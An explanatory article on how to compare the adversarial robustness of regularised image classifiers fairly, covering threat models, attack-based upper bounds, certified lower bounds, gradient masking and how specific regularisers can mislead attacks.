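# How to compare the adversarial robustness of regularised models fairly

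## What does a robustness score measure, and why can the same attack be unfair to two models?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the usual method is to take a picture the model classifies correctly and change its pixels slightly. The model may then label a cat as a truck, even though a person sees no difference. One family of methods for training classifiers to resist such changes adds a term, called a regulariser, to the quantity that training minimises. To compare the resulting models, researchers attack them and count how many test images the models still classify correctly. That count depends on both how robust a model is and how well the attack happens to work on it, and the count alone does not separate the two.

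### Norms, budgets and threat models

To say that an attack alters an image only "slightly", we need a way to measure the change. A digital colour image is a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue levels of every pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers. Each level runs from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so that the range becomes 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, ignoring sign. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget ε is the largest value allowed for whichever norm the evaluator has chosen. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attack may change all 3,072 numbers, each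 by at most 8 levels on the original 0 to 255 scale.

A robustness score is almost meaningless without its norm and budget, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow quite different changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An attack that changes each of an image's 3072 numbers by the full 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attack that spends the whole ℓ2 budget on one number shifts it by half the full range, nearly sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

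Norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular label. Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's own parameters and gradients, where a gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to raise the model's error. A transfer attack computes its perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to another. A query-based attack uses only the model's outputs and searches by trial and error. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators to assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, and to build an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but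 keep them because, they argue, a model that fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Minimum perturbations and robust accuracy

Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to image x, and y for the correct class. On n test images, the true robust accuracy is

RA(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The minimum makes this a worst case: one bad perturbation anywhere inside the budget turns an image's contribution from 1 to 0. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, the ordinary accuracy on unaltered images.

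For each image, let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, with dᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. True robust accuracy at ε is also the share of images with dᵢ > ε. Plotting that share against ε gives a robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, used such curves to compare 55 models on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran a binary search on each image for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. In practice, "minimum perturbation" means the smallest perturbation the attack finds in such a search, which can be larger than dᵢ but never smaller.

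Which of two models ranks as more robust can depend on the attack budget and on how the distances are summarised. Suppose that five images have dᵢ of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255) under one model, and 3, 3, 6, 7 and 7 under another. At a budget of 2/255, the second model leads by 100% to 60%. At 8/255, the first leads by 40% to 0%. The first has the larger mean, 6 against 5.2, and the second the larger median, 6 against 5. No attack has failed, and each ranking is correct for the measure used. Liu and colleagues attribute a published disagreement to a difference in budgets. One group had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks (the two main designs of image classifier), while another had found no advantage.

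### Regularisers, adversarial training and spatial frequency

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to minimise a task loss, L_task, which grows as the model's answers on the training images get worse. A regularised model minimises instead

L = L_task + αR

where R is the regulariser and the strength α sets its weight. R might penalise very large outputs, for example, or a loss that changes steeply around the training images. The same training with the regulariser left out yields the baseline.

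Adversarial training alters the task loss itself. It chooses weights w to minimise the average over training images of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_task(x + δ, y; w)

so an attack has to run inside the training loop, and the model learns from the perturbed images which that attack generates. The usual choice is PGD, projected gradient descent, which climbs the loss in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget. Adversarial training thus comes with a norm, a budget and an attack built in. Many regularisers have none of these. That makes them cheaper, since no attack runs during training, but it also leaves open what they protect against, if anything. Some methods combine a regulariser with adversarial training.

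Explanations of why one model is more robust than another often refer to spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The slow waves carry broad shapes and gradual shading, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and the fast ones carry fine texture, sharp edges and pixel noise. Across a CIFAR-10 image, the slowest horizontal wave completes one cycle in 32 pixels, while the fastest flips at every pixel and completes sixteen. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and removes the fast ones. A norm budget does not restrict frequency, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 can add a faint tint over the whole picture or a checkerboard of single pixels. A band-limited perturbation contains only waves from a chosen frequency range.

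### An upper bound that is looser for some models than for others

Computing true robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, so evaluators run attacks instead. If an attack succeeds on an image, a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but if it fails, a different attack might still have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) warn in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that such bounds "might be arbitrarily loose".

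An attack that overestimates robust accuracy can still rank models correctly. If it misses one in four of the vulnerable images on every model, true robust accuracies of 20% and 30% would be measured as 40% and 47.5%, which are far too high but in the right order. The ranking can be wrong when the miss rate differs between models. The following invented example shows this with 1,000 test images and one attack, run with identical settings on two models.

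| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 20% | 30% |
| Vulnerable images | 800 | 700 |
| Vulnerable images the attack finds | 450 | 600 |
| Vulnerable images the attack misses | 350 | 100 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 55% | 40% |

A's measured robust accuracy is 15 points higher than B's, although its true robust accuracy is 10 points lower. The attack missed 44% of A's vulnerable images and 14% of B's. Measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus the missed share, which is the percentage of all test images that are vulnerable but missed by the attack. B therefore keeps its lead only if A's missed share exceeds B's by less than 10 points, and here it exceeds it by 25. The evaluator sees only the bottom row, which does not show that the ranking is reversed. Using the same code, budget and number of steps for both models does not equalise the miss rates.

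Mosbach and colleagues documented a reversal of this kind on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. One of their models used logit squeezing, a regulariser that penalises large logits (the raw class scores behind a model's probabilities), together with random noise on the training images. Another used adversarial training. Under PGD with ten steps from one starting point, the logit-squeezing model scored 27.0% and the adversarially trained model 16.0%. Under PGD with 400 larger steps from each of 100 random starting points, the scores fell to 1.7% and 6.7% respectively. The short attack had therefore overstated the logit-squeezing model's robustness by at least 25.3 points and the other model's by at least 9.3. The true gaps may be larger, because the stronger attack also gives only upper bounds on robustness. Mosbach and colleagues attributed the difference to gradient masking, in which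 adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't reliably lead an attack to them.

For adversarially trained models, accuracy under the standard attacks may already be close to the true robust accuracy. The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks widely used as a standard test, and 66.56% when a further strong attack was added. This doesn't prove that the estimate is close, since both attacks could be missing the same images. Still, when a new regulariser is compared with adversarial training, the attacks probably overstate the two models' robustness by different amounts, and the difference is likely to favour the regulariser.

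### Why certified lower bounds seldom settle the matter

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It can never exceed true robust accuracy, so it gives a lower bound, whereas accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than another's measured robust accuracy on the same images and budget, the first model is more robust on those images, and no future attack can change that. In the invented example, a better attack might bring A down to 22%. To prove that B is more robust, someone would then have to certify more than 22% of the images for B, out of the 30% on which it is truly robust.

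Proofs rarely come that close unless the training was designed to make them easy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one network adversarially and used it as the teacher of a second network, whose training also minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each, so its certified accuracy was roughly zero. The student kept 36.69% accuracy under attack and had 35.84% certified. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within a percentage point, while the teacher's could be almost anywhere below 42%. The teacher ranks first on accuracy under attack and the student ranks first on certified accuracy, but neither result proves which network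 is more robust.

Certified accuracy near zero is weak evidence that a model lacks robustness. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes one network design trained in two configurations. The first reached 91.5% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while the second reached 74% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy. Retraining a regularised model until it is certifiable would produce a different model, so the comparison would no longer measure the regulariser's effect.

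Certification had nonetheless improved considerably by 2026, mostly for networks designed for it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certified networks of up to two billion parameters. Every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so a safe radius can be calculated directly from the winning class's lead over the others. With extra synthetic training data, they reached 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, without extra data, they reached 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Randomised smoothing instead averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses it and reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius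 1.5. The guarantee from smoothing is probabilistic and applies only to the averaged classifier, not to the original network.

Verifying ordinary trained networks is harder. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The competition's CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the two vision transformers in its ViT benchmark had fewer than 80,000 each. The competition also included one classifier with 138 million parameters, but with only 18 test instances.

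At the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from a specialised architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard and a mean of 53.44% over its 98 models. The best certified accuracy is below that mean, so it could not prove that its model is more robust than an average entry. ℓ2 certificates do not fill this gap either, because covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times 108/255. One model in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has 57.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255 but only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255.

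Even when two models are both trained for certification, the bounds can narrowly fail to show which is more robust. In a controlled comparison at 8/255, Melis and colleagues certified 35.60% for their own method, while a rival method kept 35.69% under AutoAttack. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the 0.09-point gap leaves the order unproven. An ordinary classifier with a regulariser added has not been trained for certification, so its true robust accuracy will usually lie between a certificate near zero and the share of images that the best attack so far has failed to break.

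## What do the main regularisers do to a model, and how might each mislead an attack?

White-box attacks follow gradients to find perturbations, and most regularisers change those gradients. A regulariser can therefore make an attack fail either by moving the nearest adversarial examples further from the image, which is real robustness, or by gradient masking, which leaves those examples where they are but makes them harder to find by following gradients. Which is more likely depends on what the added term constrains.

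### Penalties on the input gradient and the Jacobian

Let L(x) be the task loss on image x and ∇L(x) its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the linear term is largest when every entry of δ moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It then equals ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. If the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ is negligible,

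loss increase ≤ ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, produces the perturbation that reaches this bound. An input-gradient penalty adds the norm on the right to the training loss. When the penalty has strength ε, the sum L + ε‖∇L‖₁ is a first-order estimate of the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises, and computing it requires no attack.

This penalty depends only on the gradient at the clean image, so it is the same however large the curvature term is. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient with ℓ1 norm 10. At 8/255, the linear term adds at most 0.31, which raises the loss to 0.41 and lowers the probability of the correct class to about 66%. If the curvature term adds another 2 for the same perturbation, the loss reaches 2.41 and the probability falls to 9%. The other nine classes share the remaining 91%, so at least one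 of them has a higher probability than the correct class, and the model misclassifies the image.

A second loophole is that a model can shrink the gradient of its task loss by scaling up its logits. The task loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its gradient is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇zₖ, where zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny even if the logits change steeply. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no prediction, but on these images it can shrink the gradient to almost nothing. The adversarial examples remain the same, but an attack on the cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient to follow.

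Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found many images on which attacks had failed for this reason, with losses below 10⁻⁸. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class makes the loss large again. They combined this correction with two others and retested several regularised networks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The accuracy under PGD of a network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, fell from 7.50% to 2.25%. A network with an input-gradient penalty went from 12.80% to 12.79%, so tiny losses don't seem to have inflated its score. They did inflate the scores of some networks with no regulariser. One scored 6.26% under standard PGD and 0.10% after the change of target, so an uncorrected attack can overstate the baseline's robustness too.

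A Jacobian penalty acts on the logits instead of the loss. The Jacobian J is the table of all the derivatives ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To first order, the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary with class k is the logit gap z_y − zₖ divided by ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖₂. That denominator is at most √2‖J‖F, which gives

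minimum perturbation ≥ min over k ≠ y of (z_y − zₖ) / (√2‖J‖F)

Scaling the logits up now raises the penalty. Scaling them down lowers it, but the gap shrinks by the same factor, so the bound stays the same. The task loss therefore has to keep the gaps wide.

Jacobian regularisation, like the gradient penalty, controls the slope only at the training images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the regularised network's average Jacobian norm rose 75%, from 0.0315 on clean images to 0.055 on images perturbed by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The undefended network's norm rose 34%, but was still more than three times as large. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested against DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels. Unlike PGD, none of these attacks searches a fixed ℓ∞ budget in many steps, so the results are weak evidence about robustness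 to PGD.

### Penalties on curvature and on departures from linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much curvature matters when the quadratic approximation holds. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, ‖g‖ the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the sharpest upward bend in any direction. The minimum ℓ2 perturbation is then at least

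(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

with equality when the gradient points along the direction of sharpest bend. Take ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1. As ν approaches zero the distance approaches 1, and at ν = 4 it is 0.5. If the loss were linear, cutting the gradient to a tenth would increase the distance tenfold. At ν = 4 it raises the bound only from 0.5 to 0.68, and no further cut can take it past 0.71. A gradient penalty that leaves curvature alone soon stops paying.

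Their own regulariser, CURE, compares the gradient at two nearby points:

R = (1/h²) · average of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Only a few directions are sharply curved, so the method uses a z that is likely to be one of them instead of a random direction. The step h sets the scale at which the term measures curvature. The term doesn't penalise a bend much finer than h, a bend in a direction that z misses, or the slope itself.

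Low curvature makes it easier for an attack to find the adversarial examples that exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, which flattened its loss surface, and attacked both versions at 4/255. The original network's accuracy was 38.0% under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network's was 61.0% and 56.9%. A weak attack can therefore understate a regularised model's advantage by overstating the baseline's robustness. Here, the improvement was 23 points under FGSM but almost 57 under PGD.

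Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the quadratic approximation with a direct measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere in the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

For a perturbation δ of size at most ε, the change in loss is at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x), where γ is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within that range. γ therefore covers the part of the change that a gradient penalty misses. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both γ and the linear term, |δ·∇L(x)|, at the perturbation where the linear approximation fits worst. Finding that perturbation takes a gradient search during training, though a shorter one than adversarial training needs. If the search stalls, the computed γ is too small and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

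They also measured γ during adversarial training. It was around 10 when the training attack took one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Training against a weak attack had produced a highly non-linear loss surface, on which weak attacks fail. They then compared adversarial training with LLR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same architecture for both. Under a 20-step attack, adversarial training had 56.76% accuracy and LLR had 54.24%. Under their strongest attack, which tries each class in turn as the target, LLR had 51.13% and adversarial training had 48.79%. The weaker attack favoured adversarial training here, so a weak attack does not always favour the regularised model.

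Rocamora and colleagues later proposed ELLE, a cheaper linearity penalty, which *SORA* (2026) uses as a comparison method. It draws two random points xₐ and x_b from the budget around the image and a random point between them, x_c = (1 − t)xₐ + t·x_b. The penalty is

R = |L(x_c) − (1 − t)L(xₐ) − t·L(x_b)|²

This needs three forward passes and no search, but it samples typical directions, whereas an attack searches for the worst one. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so the method may barely detect a sharp bend along a single direction.

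### A gradient penalty that survived strong attacks

For years gradient penalties had fallen well short of adversarial training on ImageNet, as the bound above would suggest. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer with one of the simplest versions. They took a pretrained Swin transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions, and trained it for 100 epochs on

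0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇L‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 converts the budget into the rescaled pixel units that the network takes as input. Dividing through by 0.8 gives a strength of 1.5 on the first-order loss increase. Training used only unperturbed images. The adversarially trained rival also started from a pretrained network and ran three PGD steps per batch. The middle columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

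| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the computing time. The near-tie at smaller budgets is weaker evidence, because the adversarially trained model was trained at 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained at that budget. A stronger penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, brought accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

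The result also held up under several checks for a failing attack. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based components raised its success rate by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised model kept 63.59% accuracy against perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained model, but 54% against PGD run on it directly. If the penalty had merely made the gradients less useful to attacks, the transferred perturbations might well have lowered accuracy more than the direct ones.

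The gradient penalty doesn't directly penalise curvature, but curvature at the clean images fell anyway. The average norm of the Hessian was on the order of a million after ordinary training, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. Along the path from a clean image to its attacked version, curvature rose much faster in the penalised model than in the adversarially trained one, and the slope and the loss rose with it. This is consistent with the remaining gap in accuracy between the two models, which widened with the attack budget but stayed under 10 points up to 32/255 under 100-step PGD.

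Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the earlier failures largely to the activation function, the nonlinear function a network applies to each unit's input. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a corner at zero. GELU and SiLU are similar curves without the corner. The team changed the activation function in a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fine-tuned it briefly, and then trained each version for 50 epochs with each method.

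| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Minimising a gradient norm requires differentiating the gradient. In a ReLU network, the gradients of the logits are constant except where a ReLU switches on or off. They jump at those points, and the derivative doesn't capture the jumps. The collapse in clean accuracy shows that training failed, so the attack did not cause the low score. The experiment used only one penalty strength and one training recipe, and a weaker penalty might have preserved more clean accuracy on ReLU networks. Even smooth networks collapsed unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a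 very low initial learning rate.

With ReLU, the penalty was 25 points worse than adversarial training, but with GELU it was less than 3 points worse. Both measurements are sound, but each result applies to the regulariser combined with a particular architecture. A comparison limited to one activation function cannot separate the effects of the two.

Corners in a network's function can also mislead attacks. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in a small network on or off and changed 20.60% of its max-pooling choices (which of several values the network keeps as the largest). The gradient at the clean image then describes a different set of active units from the one that classifies the perturbed image. Correcting for this by substituting smooth functions when computing gradients usually changed PGD's results by about one point, but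 it changed FGSM's by more than ten on one network. Comparing a smooth regularised model with a ReLU baseline therefore varies the attack's difficulty as well as the training.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Both figures are far below the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines the curvature of the activation function as an architectural factor in its own right, also using AutoAttack.

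Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty on the gradient's direction alone, which trains the gradient of a class's logit to match the edges in the image. The resulting Swin transformer had 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. This is well below the 51.58% from the norm penalty, but surprisingly high for a term that doesn't limit how steep the loss can be.

### Squeezing logits and pairing clean images

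Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits, R = ‖z(x)‖. It grew out of clean logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had included as a control. Clean logit pairing draws two training images at random, usually from different classes, and penalises the difference between their logits:

R = average over random pairs of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Kannan and colleagues were surprised to find that this raised accuracy under attack on two small datasets. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small and the model less confident, so they tried penalising the logits directly.

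Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, gave an argument for why this might help. If the logits were linear in the pixels, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that turns class y into class k would be

(z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖₁

The argument for penalising large logits starts from the observation that adversarial training shrinks both the logit gap in the numerator and the gradient gap in the denominator, and shrinks the gradient gap more. The idea was that forcing the logits down might bring the gradients down too. But nothing in the penalty makes the denominator shrink faster than the numerator. For example, dividing every logit by ten divides both gaps by ten, which leaves the ratio, the model's predictions and its true robust accuracy unchanged.

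Their own experiments support this. On MNIST, strong squeezing gave 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD without noise and 76% with Gaussian noise on the training images. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less confident answers, slightly reduced robustness when used alone. They suggested that the regularisers flatten the model only at the training images and that noise extends the flattening to the area around them.

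This extension may also mislead an attack. In their tests, lower noise levels gave better scores against FGSM, and higher levels against iterative attacks and attacks with a random first step. A small patch of flat loss around the image is enough to defeat a single step from its centre, even if the loss rises steeply beyond the patch. Squeezed logits also make the attack harder, because when all the probabilities are nearly equal, the cross-entropy gradient averages over every rival class instead of pointing towards the nearest one. Shafahi and colleagues reported about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under iterative white-box attacks, slightly above adversarial training, but the accuracy of a similar combination of squeezing and noise collapsed when Mosbach and colleagues used more steps and restarts.

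### Tying the attacked output to the clean output

A consistency term runs an attack during training and penalises the change in the model's output. Adversarial logit pairing, the main proposal of Kannan and colleagues, keeps adversarial training's classification loss and adds

R = average of ‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖²

where δ comes from PGD. The classification loss only asks for the correct label on both images. The extra term also asks the network to treat them as nearly the same picture.

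TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, applies the classification loss to clean images alone. In the form that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, give, it minimises

L(x) + α · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attacked probabilities p(x + δ) are from the clean ones p(x). The aim is to separate the error of misclassifying the clean image from the error of having a decision boundary too close to it, and to let α set the balance between them.

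Neither term measures whether the prediction changes. With two classes, an attack that lowers the correct class from 90% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.226, though the model is still right. The divergence is only 0.020 if the correct class falls from 55% to 45%, which makes the model wrong. A model can therefore lower the term by becoming less confident everywhere, and only the classification loss penalises this.

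The penalty also depends on the perturbations that the training attack finds. Training can reduce it by making the outputs stable throughout the perturbation budget, or by changing the loss surface so that this attack ends at a harmless perturbation. An evaluation with a similar attack can't distinguish the two. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255 for adversarial logit pairing, against 3.9% for their adversarial training without it. Their attacks took at most ten steps and aimed at a random or the least likely class, which is harder than causing any error. Such a large gain under these limited attacks could have come from either effect.

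### Matching similarities from mouse cortex or from pixels

Some regularisers constrain how a network relates whole images to one another. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision. The recordings were noisy, so they trained a small network to predict the responses and used its predictions instead. For each pair of images i and j they computed S_neural, the cosine similarity between the two predicted patterns of activity. They then trained an image classifier with the added term

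R = [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

S_CNN is the similarity between the classifier's own internal features for the same two images, averaged over five layers using learned weights. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so differences between very similar pairs count for more.

The argument is by analogy with animal vision, which small perturbations barely affect. A network that organises images as a visual cortex does might share that stability. But the regularisation term compares different photographs with each other, not a photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vectors, so the term does not limit how sharply the features change with the input. The layer weights usually settled on a single early layer, so later layers can still amplify small differences.

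Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the cortical similarities correlate at 0.83 with plain pixel similarities, the cosine between two images' mean-subtracted pixel values. They replaced the cortical target with a thresholded pixel similarity. With the usual threshold of 0.8, the target is close to 1 for pairs with pixel similarity above 0.8, close to −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for the rest. A pair at 0.81 should therefore produce nearly parallel features, and a pair at 0.79 perpendicular ones. They interpret this as teaching the first layers to treat very similar images as small perturbations of one another.

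An adversarial copy would fall well inside that threshold. For example, if a greyscale CIFAR-10 image has pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding an unrelated pattern of ±8/255 at every pixel gives a copy whose similarity to the original is about 0.99. However, the pairs used in training are natural images, and the differences between them may not include the directions an attack would use.

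Since the term involves no attack and no gradients, there is no particular reason to expect it to mask gradients, though it still might. A more specific concern is a shift in frequency. Attias and colleagues found that the smallest perturbations that fool their regularised models contain relatively more low-frequency content than those that fool the baseline. A transfer attack computed on the baseline may use much of its budget on fine patterns that barely affect the regularised model. Its failure would then be poor evidence that the model resists coarser perturbations.

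### Frequency regularisers and blurring

The name "frequency regulariser" covers methods that do quite different things. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, add to adversarial training the term

R = average of ‖F(z(x)) − F(z(x + δ))‖₁

where F is the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. The transform acts on the model's outputs, which for CIFAR-10 are ten class scores, and not on the image. It is linear and loses no information, so the term is zero exactly when the two sets of logits agree. With squared differences it would be adversarial logit pairing multiplied by a constant. The regulariser is therefore best understood as a consistency term, and it places no direct restriction on the image frequencies that the model uses.

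It also shows the uneven effect on attacks expected of a consistency term. Huang and colleagues compared two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, both with weights averaged over the later epochs. Adding the regulariser raised accuracy from 55.18% to 60.12% under 20-step PGD, but only from 52.25% to 54.35% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell by five points. PGD overstated robustness relative to AutoAttack by 2.9 points without the regulariser and by 5.8 points with it. The improvement held under AutoAttack, but it was less than half the size of the improvement under PGD.

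Zhang and colleagues instead try to make the model use high frequencies more, because they argue that adversarial training makes models neglect them. They split the network's internal features into high- and low-frequency parts, reprocess the high-frequency part, and add a regulariser to correct the imbalance. Their splitting method normally uses random noise, which would make the gradients vary between runs. They fix the noise and keep the operation differentiable, partly to avoid gradient masking.

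Blurring the input is the most direct way to make a model ignore high frequencies, though it is not strictly a regulariser because it adds nothing to the loss. If B is the blur, the model computes f(Bx) instead of f(x). Replacing each pixel by the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood cuts a checkerboard of ±8/255 to about ±0.9/255 but leaves a uniform tint of 8/255 unchanged. An attacker who knows about the blur can use the whole ℓ∞ budget on low-frequency perturbations.

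An evaluator who attacks the model without the blur and adds it afterwards can overestimate the model's robustness. Huang and colleagues filtered images that PGD had already perturbed, to study which frequencies matter. On an ordinarily trained network, a low-pass filter raised accuracy on these images from 0% to 39.25%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.56% to 80.7%. The 39.25% would be a badly misleading measure of robustness, because the attack did not account for the filter. A blur is differentiable, so an attack can include it when computing gradients, which shifts the perturbation towards the frequencies that the blur lets through.

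## How strong must a gradient attack be before its result counts?

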